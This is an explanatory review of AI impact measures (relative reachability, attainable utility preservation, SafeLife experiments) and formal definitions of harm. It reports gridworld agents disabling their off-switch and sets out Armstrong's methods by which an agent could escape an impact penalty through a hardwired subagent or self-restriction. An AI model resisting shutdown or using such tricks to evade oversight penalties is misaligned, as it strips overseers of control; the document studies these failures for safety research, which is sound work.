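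She also recounted Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water was ordinary, someone can refill the bucket from the pool and nothing is lost, but if it was special in some way, the loss may be permanent. Whether all full buckets count as the same state therefore depends on what somebody wanted the water for.

Weighting the states adds the same information more openly. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, possibly learned from human feedback, because people value being able to reach some states much more than others. If vase A is an heirloom and every configuration with A whole counts three times as much as the rest, the penalty for breaking A is 12/16 = 0.75, while the penalty for breaking B is still 0.5. The designer could also score sets of states. With only three sets, "A is whole", "B is whole" and "C is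 whole", the penalty for each breakage is exactly one third, so it no longer shrinks for later vases. Most people would want this from the measure, and it works because somebody has specified that the vases are what matters in the room.

The formula counts only the time the agent needs to reach a state, so a state that the agent can reach in one step looks almost as available as before, even if that step uses a lot of other resources. Krakovna also grants that people may care about effects that take away no options.

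### Losses, gains and the off-switch

Relative reachability and AUP, the penalty on changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, share a general form:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = Σ*ₓ* *wₓ* · *f*(*Vₓ*(*b*) − *Vₓ*(*s*))

*Vₓ* is how well the agent can do at *x*, which may be a state to reach or a goal to pursue, and *wₓ* is the weight given to *x*. The function *f* either counts only losses or takes the absolute value, which also counts gains. Relative reachability was first defined with losses only and AUP with both losses and gains, but either measure can use either function.

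In an example with two vases, vase B would have broken by default, but the agent saves it and breaks vase A. Two configurations are reachable whether or not the agent acts, so counting them shows no change. The loss-only penalty is 1/4, because the configuration in which only A is whole is no longer reachable. The two-sided penalty is 1/2, because it also counts the newly reachable configuration in which only B is whole.

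An experiment with an off-switch shows why a designer might want to count gains as well as losses. In a gridworld from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), the episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within two time steps, and the agent needs longer than that to reach its goal. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in this world with the starting-state and inaction baselines. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty, probably because disabling it is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility let the agent disable the switch when they counted only losses, but prevented it from doing so when they also counted gains.

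An agent that does nothing gets switched off, after which it can reach nothing. Compared with that baseline, staying on can only add options, and a loss-only measure doesn't penalize added options. The same reasoning would apply to any agent that gains power or resources without giving anything up. The test is narrow, though. The result did not carry over to another gridworld in which interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode, and Krakovna and colleagues had no results of their own for the stepwise baseline.

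Counting gains also has a drawback, because it penalizes the agent for preventing damage. If one of the three vases was going to break and the agent saves it, four more configurations are reachable than in the baseline, and the two-sided penalty is 0.5, the same as for breaking one. This fault, which plain distance also has, is why two-sided penalties led to offsetting in the conveyor-belt test. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties can keep an agent from making desirable changes. Disabling a switch and saving a vase both add options, so a designer who wants to forbid the first and allow the second must distinguish them in some other way.

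Part of the difficulty is that these options belong to the agent. *R* is defined by the best policy the agent could follow, so an agent that locked its user out of the kitchen and kept the key would lose no options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism of both AUP and the future-task reward. It proposes putting first a constraint based on harm to the recipient of the agent's care, and letting the agent pursue its own objective within that constraint. This answers the kitchen objection, but the designer then has to define harm to the recipient.

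### A reward for keeping future tasks possible

Relative reachability began as a formula that seemed to capture impact. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive something like it from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may later want something else done in the same place. Breaking a vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it, and it would not matter in a room that nobody would ever use again.

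They give the agent an extra reward for being able to carry out an unknown future task:

extra reward = β · *D* · Σ*ᵢ* *F*(*i*) · *Vᵢ*(*s*)

Each future task *i* is to reach a particular state. *Vᵢ*(*s*) is the average of γ*ᴺ*, where *N* is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that state from *s*. *D* is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before that, which treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. *F*(*i*) is the probability of task *i*, and in the paper every state is equally likely to be the goal. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the formula would reward reversibility.

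Equal probabilities imply that a user is as likely to want the three vases broken as whole, so they are less neutral than they look. They also depend on how the designer divided the world into states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that later work learn the distribution from human feedback.

To keep this reward from causing interference, the paper compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy. Both set out for the same goal state, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. If the real agent needs *N* steps and the reference agent needs *N′*, the value of the task is the average of γ to the power max(*N*, *N′*). Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent is four steps from the goal. The real agent earns 0.9⁴ = 0.66 whether it is two steps away or four, so it gains nothing by improving on the default. If it is six steps away, it earns only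 0.9⁶ = 0.53.

This removes interference in a deterministic world. The larger of *N* and *N′* is never less than *N′*, so no task can be worth more than γ to the power *N′*. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets exactly that amount on every task. No other policy can get a higher total over all tasks and time steps, so an agent without a task of its own has nothing to gain by interfering.

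The link with relative reachability takes one more line. In the deterministic case, the value of a task is the smaller of the two reachabilities, *R*(*s*; *x*) and *R*(*b*; *x*), and the smaller of two numbers equals the second minus any shortfall of the first:

min(*R*(*s*; *x*), *R*(*b*; *x*)) = *R*(*b*; *x*) − max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The last term, averaged over all states, is the relative reachability penalty. The other term on the right depends only on the baseline. If the baseline runs from the start, the agent cannot affect it, and the two methods reward the same behaviour apart from how they weight time. This equivalence fails with a stepwise baseline, because the agent's past actions help determine the baseline. The agent can then raise the baseline term by keeping the sushi off the belt.

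The proof breaks down when outcomes depend on chance, as in the case of the person who has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Suppose a future task needs the vase whole, and ignore discounting. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives with probability 0.9 in both the agent's world and the reference agent's world. The formula treats these as separate draws, so the probability that both vases survive is only 0.81. If the agent bars the door, its own vase is certain to survive and the probability rises to 0.9, which gives the agent an incentive to interfere. In a simulator that replays the same chance events in both worlds, the probability is 0.9 whether or not the agent interferes, so the incentive disappears. Krakovna added to her AXRP interview that an agent with a leftover incentive to interfere might try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and stop people from closing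 off options.

In the same interview, Daniel Filan pointed out a different gap in the definition of interference. It specifies which policy should rank highest when the agent has no task, but not how to rank the others, and the agent will be following one of those others once it has a task. Krakovna agreed and called the definition a candidate that was not quite right.

### How the future-task reward performed

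Krakovna and colleagues compared the method against no extra reward and against a reward for reversibility. Besides Sushi and Box, they used a room with a vase on the shortest path and two puzzles called Soko-coin, in which the agent collects two or three coins with the same number of boxes in the way. Coins vanish when the agent collects them, so the task always makes the starting state unreachable. The agent can save time by pushing boxes into places they can't leave. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

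| Extra reward | Vase on path | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward worked only where the agent could finish without doing anything irreversible. The exact future-task reward avoided every side effect in the worlds where it could run, but it could not run with as many as three coins and three boxes. The neural network, which takes a state and a goal and estimates the value of heading for that goal, could handle the larger puzzle, but it still left about a third of the side effects that an unrestrained agent would cause there, compared with 12% in the simplest room. The reference agent made no difference to these four columns because nothing in those worlds changes by itself.

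These results use less hidden information about people than the 2018 results, whose penalty weights depended on the designer's true preferences. Here the researchers needed to know only the task, because they chose the largest penalty weight β that still let the agent earn the full task reward, or 90% of it with the network. This rule assumes that the task is worth doing. If the agent could complete a task only by wrecking the room, the rule would lower β until the agent wrecked it.

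### Larger worlds

Exact reachability needs a number for every pair of states, so, as *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* notes, the work grows with the square of the number of states. Twenty vases have about a million configurations and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues proposed tracking a set of representative states, and a version that gives partial credit for getting close. An agent that can reach a state at distance δ from the target gets credit of *e* to the power −δ, which is 1 for the target and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. This makes large worlds more manageable, but somebody has to supply the distance. If δ is small between a cracked vase and a whole one, the agent may crack vases with little penalty.

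In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) went back to measuring distance directly. They proved that the total size of their penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. One way to get this property is to penalize each increase in the agent's distance from the baseline and credit each decrease, so that a step away and a step back cancel. An agent could then open and close a door with no net penalty, but it could also cut the power to a house for an hour if it restored the power by the end. Griffin and colleagues report that the penalty prevented side effects in a range of gridworlds without stopping the agent from finishing its task, and that it works with learning algorithms that have no model of the world. They also worked out when a wrongly chosen penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, which matters because the designer has to choose the distance measure.

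Relative reachability seems to have had little further development. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) discusses it but builds on AUP, replacing AUP's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions. It describes relative reachability as a penalty on losing access to "desirable states", but the 2018 formula counts all states equally, and desirability can enter only through its optional weights.

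## Does keeping arbitrary goals achievable protect the goals people have?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states in relative reachability with a list of goals, which a program can generate at random. Alex Turner, who devised the method in 2018, argues that an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. In his example, a bomb matters to people because it ruins lives, and nobody would care if it went off in an empty desert. The agent hasn't been told what people want, so AUP measures the agent's own ability to pursue various goals as a stand-in for people's ability to get what they want.

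In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) expect designers to get the reward wrong at first. They describe reward design as a game with several rounds, in which designers supply a reward, watch what the agent does and correct the reward. Correcting the reward is enough if a factory robot goes to the wrong place, but not if it breaks an expensive machine and can no longer do what the designers wanted. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is meant to keep the agent able to pursue the right goal once somebody supplies it.

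### How the penalty works

The designer gives the agent its task reward *R* and a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on. In the 2019 experiments, a program drew a random number between 0 and 1 for every state and used those numbers as an auxiliary reward. The agent never has to pursue the auxiliary goals, but for each goal *i* it learns Q-values *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*), which track how well it could pursue that goal after taking action *a* in state *s*.

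The penalty for an action adds up the changes in these abilities, compared with the no-op ∅:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ*ᵢ* |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

This is the stepwise inaction baseline, and the absolute value means that gains in ability count as well as losses. The agent then divides by a scaling term, which is its total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing for a step:

scale(*s*) = Σ*ᵢ* *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

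Its final reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the vase example, suppose that the robot has three auxiliary goals and that its Q-values are as follows.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Step forward, breaking the vase | Step aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Reach the far wall | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
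| Reach the door | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The scale is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.0. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for stepping forward is 0.67 × 1.0 / 2.0, or about 0.34, and the penalty for stepping aside is about 0.03. If every other step on either route has the same penalty as stepping aside, the straight route falls from 0.81 to 0.42 and the detour from 0.66 to 0.52. The robot takes the detour, even though the penalty contains no term for vases. It also receives a small penalty for every ordinary move, because moving brings it closer to some goals and further from others.

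The penalty is divided by a scaling term because the units of a reward are arbitrary. Without this term, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would also multiply the penalty by ten. A designer can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action, which in Turner's 2018 version was making a single paperclip.

Turner and colleagues say that λ, the weight on the penalty, loosely expresses how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. In their experiments, the agent never finishes the task if λ is above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can pursue nothing afterwards and every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero. The penalty then equals the scale it is divided by, which leaves the agent a reward of 1 − λ for finishing, or 0.33 when λ is 0.67.

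### The bet on correlated goals

AUP protects people only if the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others. Turner and colleagues give everyday examples of this. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, and paint spilled in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. If most goals are linked like this, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if it isn't among them.

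*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) also describes the problem as a game between a person and an AI that learns its objective only after a delay. Until then, the AI does whatever is best on average across the plausible objectives. Someone has to decide which objectives are plausible. Using random rewards avoids that decision by treating meaningless objectives the same as sensible ones.

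The room with three vases that nobody can repair shows how random goals can still be used to detect damage. Suppose each of the eight configurations gets its own random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent is patient enough that only the best reachable configuration matters. The best of *n* such rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Vases broken | Configurations still reachable | Average best reward | Share lost with the latest vase |
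|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.89 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 17% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 25% |

Each further vase broken adds a larger penalty than the one before, whereas under relative reachability it adds a smaller one. A few random goals are also enough to detect the damage, even if none of them resembles "do not break vases". For half of all random goals, the best configuration has the first vase whole, so breaking it makes those goals harder to achieve. With five random goals, the chance that none becomes harder to achieve is 1 in 32.

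The method protects each vase less when there are more of them. In the same calculation with ten vases, breaking the first lowers the best achievable score by only 0.1% on average, because the 512 remaining configurations almost always include one nearly as good as the best of the original 1,024. To protect that vase as strongly as the first of three, λ would have to be about a hundred times larger, and the agent would then never finish an episode. This happens because each configuration's score is unrelated to the scores of similar ones, so an agent with many options can almost always find another high score.

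The reversibility proof in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* also puts an upper limit on AUP's penalty for an action that the agent can easily reverse. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can get from each of two states to the other within *k* steps, the highest discounted total reward it can get from one state differs from the other's by at most (1 − γ*ᵏ*)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.97 and *k* at 3, this is about 2.9 out of a possible 33, so AUP penalizes the agent only slightly for moving a crate that it could move back. But the proof gives no minimum penalty for harmful actions.

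Keeping arbitrary goals achievable would do almost nothing to prevent some harms. Suppose a household robot reads its user's diary and puts it back exactly where it was. The robot can still bring about every arrangement of the house that it could before, so goals defined over those arrangements are just as achievable, but the user can no longer keep the diary private. The achievability of arbitrary goals plausibly correlates with that of people's goals when both depend on the same objects and space, but the correlation is much weaker when what people care about doesn't affect the robot's physical abilities.

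### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. In Options, an agent taking the shortest path pushes a crate into a corner permanently. In Damage, an agent taking the shortest path runs into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction, an off-switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. In Offset, the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting it back. In Interference, a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent should not block it.

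The agent received 1 point for completing its task. The side effect took 2 points off its score, but the agent never saw this deduction. Each trial used 30 random auxiliary rewards, with γ at 0.996 and λ at 0.67. The agent learned its Q-values over 6,000 episodes, acting entirely at random in the first 4,000. The "model-free" version relied on these values alone, while the full version also planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The other versions each change one design choice. A pass means the best available outcome.

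| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
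| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The researchers also varied the number of auxiliary rewards and found that five were enough to avoid side effects. They take this as evidence for the correlation, because without it they would have expected to need an enormous number before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". The vase calculation suggests a more modest reading, because in a small world an irreversible act rules out a large share of the states, and a handful of random goals will probably include one that required those states. The result shows that random goals can detect lost options, but not that they track what people value.

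The table also doesn't show that random goals work better than counting states. Relative reachability failed two tests, but Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. AUP has a clearer advantage in computation, because it needs one set of Q-values per goal, while relative reachability needs a number for every pair of states.

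The results also depended on the settings. With a low discount factor, the agent's immediate surroundings dominated its auxiliary Q-values, so the penalty just for moving was large. With a small λ, side effects returned in Options. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent behaves effectively. Armstrong and Levinstein had worried that a designer lowering λ this way might skip over the safe range, or that there might not be one. Tests in five small worlds with one known side effect each can't show whether either problem would arise in a larger world, and somebody still has to judge when the agent is useful enough to stop lowering λ.

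For larger worlds, Turner and colleagues propose auxiliary goals related to the agent's work. A designer could train a factory agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep the Q-values from each stage. The agent would later be penalized for anything it did that affected vases, cleanliness or equipment, and the designer wouldn't need to list forbidden acts. This is probably better than drawing goals at random, but it is no longer value-free, because people choose the training tasks based on what they care about in a factory.

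### Why the model-free agent disabled its off-switch

The model-free agent failed Correction because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose the single auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent is still running. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 250 when γ is 0.996. Waiting one step is worth γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because a Q-value assumes that the agent will then do whatever is best for the auxiliary goal, which is to disable the switch on the next step, while there is still time to avoid shutdown.

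The penalty is the difference, which is one point. After dividing by the scale of 249 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67, the agent is penalized less than 0.003 for making itself impossible to switch off. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values it would not complete a task in any of these worlds.

The full version fixes this with inaction rollouts, which compare disabling the switch and then waiting with only waiting. If the agent only waits, it is switched off and its auxiliary Q-values fall to zero, so the two cases differ by about 250 points. Counting gains is also essential, because the version that counts only losses still disabled the switch, as loss-only penalties with an inaction baseline did for Krakovna and colleagues.

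The test assumes that the agent should accept shutdown, but nothing in the gridworld identifies the switch as a supervisor's instruction rather than a fault that a useful machine should repair. AUP discourages overriding an instruction and repairing a fault equally, because both keep the agent running. This is a sensible way to err for an agent that might have the wrong goal, but it doesn't depend on who is entitled to switch the agent off.

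### SafeLife

The gridworlds have a few dozen states, while the levels in *SafeLife 1.0* have billions. The SafeLife levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only when two or three are. A small change can therefore spread a long way. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy a live cell next to it. It also freezes the cells around it, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by approaching.

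The agent earns reward for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns are scattered among these and don't affect the reward. At the end, the researchers compare the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent. A score of 0 is perfect, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4. *SafeLife 1.0* forbids training penalties that single out green cells. The test's designers decided that green patterns matter, and the agent has to leave them alone without being told.

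Drawing a random reward for each of billions of states would give the agent goals too complicated to learn. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli therefore generated a single auxiliary goal from images of the grid. The agent first collects the images by acting at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network called an autoencoder then learns to compress each image into one number from which it can roughly reconstruct the image. That number becomes the auxiliary reward. It summarizes something about how the grid looks, but the researchers didn't choose what.

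The agent spends the next million steps learning Q-values for this goal. It then trains on its real task for 3.9 million steps, while λ rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. Unlike the gridworld formula, the formula here averages over the auxiliary goals, if there are several, and has no scaling term.

The percentages are relative to an agent that used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), but had no penalty.

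| Task | What the agent had to do | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Build grey patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still | Build grey patterns with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks, but by very different amounts. It also took longer on append-still, averaging about 780 steps per episode against 472 for plain PPO. The strongest evidence comes from append-spawn, where the world keeps changing by itself and AUP still earned more reward with fewer than half the side effects.

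On the other three tasks, a much cruder method competed well with AUP. It penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting condition. This penalty had fewer side effects than AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still, and both methods did well on append-still-easy, but it earned less reward than AUP on all three. The test favours this penalty where nothing changes by itself, because counting changed cells is then very close to what the test measures. On append-spawn the advantage disappeared, and the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

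The 27.8% figure probably overstates AUP's benefit. The largest reduction came on append-still-easy, the only task on which the researchers tuned their settings before using them on every task. In separate runs on append-still-easy with the same default settings, AUP caused just over half the side effects that PPO did and earned 98% of PPO's reward.

They also tested the agents on their training levels, usually eight per group. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but even the worst AUP setting beat plain PPO at every number tested. When every episode used a new level, an autoencoder that compressed each image into 16 numbers could still cut side effects substantially without reducing reward.

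Raising λ made the agent more cautious at first, and then it stopped moving entirely. To prevent this, λ was increased gradually during training so that the agent could learn the task first, since an agent that faces a large penalty too early avoids it by doing nothing. The useful range of λ therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the task. AUP also does not prevent damage while the agent is still learning.

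### Why did one random goal work?

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suspect that destroying patterns makes a wide range of goals harder, so measuring the effect on almost any one goal will reveal the damage. If so, adding more auxiliary goals should help, or at least do no harm. It did help in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, which surprised the researchers.

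They also raise the possibility that the penalty helps the agent learn its task. AUP learned faster than plain PPO once the penalty began, and on two tasks it ended with more reward. Extra rewards can speed up learning by guiding an agent towards useful behaviour, though designing them usually requires knowledge of the task. If the random auxiliary goal did this, some of the reduction in side effects may have come from more competent play rather than from the goal standing in for anyone's values.

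A version that used a random combination of pixels instead of the autoencoder barely reduced side effects on most tasks but cut them by 48% on append-spawn. So some arbitrary goals work much better than others, at least on some tasks, and nobody has explained how to tell which goals will work better.

SafeLife's navigation levels would have tested the theory more directly. In these levels, the agent has to cross either green patterns that never recover or yellow ones that soon grow back. An agent that preserves future options should cross the yellow ones. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli left these levels for future work. They also noted that an agent's auxiliary Q-values may miss effects far from the agent. This matters less on a grid where an agent touches only neighbouring cells than it would for an agent whose actions affect people in another city.

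### The subagent objection

AUP measures what the agent itself could do. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that a clever agent could keep this measure constant while something else carries out its task. His example is a small world with a blue button and a red button. The agent's task is to get the blue button pressed, and any robot may press it. The single auxiliary goal is to have a robot press the red button.

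The agent starts eight moves from the red button. With a discount factor of 0.9, its ability to achieve the auxiliary goal is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The short route to the blue button passes next to the red one, where this ability would rise to 0.9. Suppose the penalty counts increases in ability, measured against what the agent could achieve if it had done nothing from the start. The short route would then incur a penalty for an increase of 0.47, so the agent takes a longer route.

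The agent can also build a second robot from nearby parts and hardwire it to walk the short route. When this subagent passes the red button, the agent is still eight moves away and can't redirect it. The agent's own ability is still 0.43, so there is no penalty. The agent escapes the penalty by giving up control of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed orders, the agent could tell it to step onto the red button, and the penalty would return.

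The stepwise baseline makes the trick easier. An agent is never penalized for doing nothing, so once the subagent exists, the agent can sit still forever. Only building the subagent could incur a penalty, and the agent avoids this by programming the subagent to stay still for its first two turns. When the subagent is activated, the agent's best route to the red button is the same as before, and two turns later the subagent can do anything.

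Inaction rollouts close part of this loophole. They simulate a future in which the agent does nothing, which is also what the agent is really doing, so the subagent can't behave well in the simulation and badly in reality. According to Armstrong, the subagent then has to respect some limits, but they are weaker than the agent's were, because it only has to avoid pressing the red button, whereas the agent had to avoid becoming *able* to press it easily.

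Penalties for losing ability are harder to escape. If there is only one pair of legs in Armstrong's world and the agent gives them to an independent subagent, the agent can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss. Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine AUP's aim of limiting power more than they undermine relative reachability's aim of keeping enough options open. Penalizing both losses and gains makes it harder, but not impossible, to use a subagent to escape the penalty. Armstrong compares the agent to a person who has to keep little cash in hand without losing the ability to get more. They can spend the cash and keep a bank card that they never use.

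The agent can also lower AUP's penalty without building a second robot, by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty is based on what the agent could do next. If the agent locked its joints so that it could not turn while walking, it could walk straight past the red button, because it would have no way of stopping there. A rule against subagents would not cover this, and it would be hard to write, since a hardwired robot that can only walk straight ahead differs little from a rolling boulder.

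These arguments rest on toy worlds rather than experiments with trained agents. An agent with many auxiliary goals would have to keep its ability to achieve each of them roughly constant while the subagent worked, and Armstrong accepts that this imposes many constraints. He replies that a capable agent would also have many more ways to meet them. It would only need to get the penalty below what it would incur by doing the task itself, not all the way to zero.

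### Replies and repairs

In the discussion under *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, one reader traced the loophole to AUP's failure to distinguish a subagent from a human. The reader gave the analogy of two parents whose son breaks a vase. People use a complicated web of rules to decide whether the parents are responsible, taking into account the son's age and much else. The reader expected that a robust impact measure would need similar detail about its surroundings. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a red herring and saying that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments. However, SafeLife agents could not build and program a helper, so their success is not evidence against Armstrong's argument.

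Turner also proposed a fix in 2020. An agent usually seeks power to achieve its own goal, so he replaced the random goals with the task reward itself. The agent still earns reward for doing the task but is penalized for becoming better able to do it than if it had waited. The penalty now measures the same power the agent wants, so the agent can't avoid it by gaining power that unrelated goals don't measure. He tested this version only in the off-switch world, where the agent accepted shutdown once λ was above 0.125.

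Armstrong found a way round this too. Suppose that building a subagent takes *N* turns. The agent programs the subagent so that, if the agent finishes it on time, the subagent holds the agent back for one turn before starting the task. If the agent finishes it one turn late, the subagent starts the task immediately. Working on the subagent and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected task reward, so building it carries no penalty. Turner largely agreed that an agent can defeat AUP by restricting its own future actions, though he thought further design changes might still solve the problem.

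The repair also gives up much of the protection against ordinary side effects. Breaking a vase that has nothing to do with the task doesn't affect the agent's ability to do the task, so the agent isn't penalized. A penalty on the agent's power might prevent a catastrophe without preventing ordinary damage like this.

### Turner's later assessment

At the end of his series of essays on impact in 2020, Turner gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for agents less capable than humans across a very wide range of real-world tasks. He gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophes exists. In his 2022 doctoral thesis, Turner still presented AUP as a way to produce cautious behaviour, but said he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

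Later that year he called AUP pointless for aligning highly capable AI and wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier. He still admired the SafeLife result, in which keeping a single random objective achievable was enough to make an agent careful.

In 2024 he gave a more specific reason for his doubts. He had expected advanced AI to come from robots and reinforcement learning, but it came from systems trained on language. He found it hard to imagine that a robot built on such a system would know its user wanted a clean room and still break vases to finish sooner. If it did break one, it would more likely have mispredicted what its movements would do. AUP would be little help in that case, since the agent would use the same faulty predictions to calculate its penalty. He acknowledged that AUP might one day prompt AI agents to check with people before drastic actions, but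 said that simply asking them to check might work as well.

Researchers still use parts of the method, but usually alongside more direct information about what people want. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines a version of AUP with four other components, including deference to humans, truthfulness and keeping the off-switch available. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the random goals with evaluators' scores and tunes λ from observed losses. Both the scores and the losses reflect human judgements about what counts as a bad outcome.

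## What do formal definitions of harm require?

Impact measures penalize an agent for changing the world or its own options, whether or not anyone ends up worse off. Philosophers usually define harm by starting with the person affected. According to the *counterfactual comparative account*, an act harms someone if they would have been better off overall had it not happened. This resembles an inaction baseline, but it compares the person's well-being rather than the state of the world. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this account as the most widely accepted definition of harm and expresses it as a formula.

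### Two problems for the comparative account

The account gives odd results in cases of *preemption*, where something else would have done the same damage anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses an example from Ben Bradley's *Doing Away with Harm* (2012). Batman dies of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him.

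The account also fails to separate harming people from failing to benefit them. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by this account Batman has harmed him. Bradley thought both problems were very serious. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted philosophers to replace it with better-behaved concepts. Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg discussed the golf club example in 2021, along with cases against several rival definitions.

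Under this definition, a machine could destroy anything that was about to be lost anyway without doing harm. It would also count as harming everyone it could have helped but didn't.

Justin Klocksiem defended the comparative account in 2012, and Neil Feit published *Harming by Failing to Benefit* in 2019. Others changed the definition. Elizabeth Harman proposed in 2009 that causing someone pain, disease, disability or death harms them, with no comparison needed. Richens and colleagues reply that a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot has harmed the winner, although owning half a jackpot is not a bad state. Thomas Bontly kept the comparison in 2016 but required it to specify both the acts and the outcomes being compared. In his version, an act harms someone if doing it rather than some alternative causes a worse state of affairs rather than a better one.

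Both groups of 2022 authors noticed that the same puzzles appear in research on causation, where mathematical tools for handling them already existed.

### How a causal model answers "what if"

A *causal model* is a list of variables and equations. Some variables represent background facts and are taken as given. Each of the others has an equation showing how it depends on other variables. Once the background variables are fixed, the equations determine the rest.

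Richens and colleagues use the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Three independent background facts determine what happens to each patient. Half of patients are robust enough to recover without help, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have an allergy that makes treatment 2 fatal. The equations are then:

- An untreated patient recovers if robust.
- A patient on treatment 1 recovers if robust or not resistant.
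- A patient on treatment 2 recovers unless allergic.

Suppose a patient takes treatment 2 and dies. To find out whether they would have lived without it, one first infers from the death that the patient was allergic, which is a background fact. One then changes the treatment to "no treatment", keeps the background facts fixed and solves the equations again. An untreated patient recovers if robust. One learns nothing about robustness from the death, so the chance that this patient would have lived is 50%.

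*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) connects this method with the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 called the resulting scenario "the closest possible world". The paper also describes a basic check called consistency, which requires that setting a variable to the value it already had leaves everything else unchanged.

### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues define the harm done by an action *a* that led to outcome *y* as

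*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ P(*y′* | *a*, *y*) · max(0, *U*(*ā*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *y*))

Here *ā* is a default action chosen for comparison, and *U* is the utility function of the person affected. P(*y′* | *a*, *y*) is the probability, given what actually happened, that the default action would have led to outcome *y′*. The sum runs over every such outcome, but only those that would have left the person better off add to the harm. The rest count towards a matching measure of benefit.

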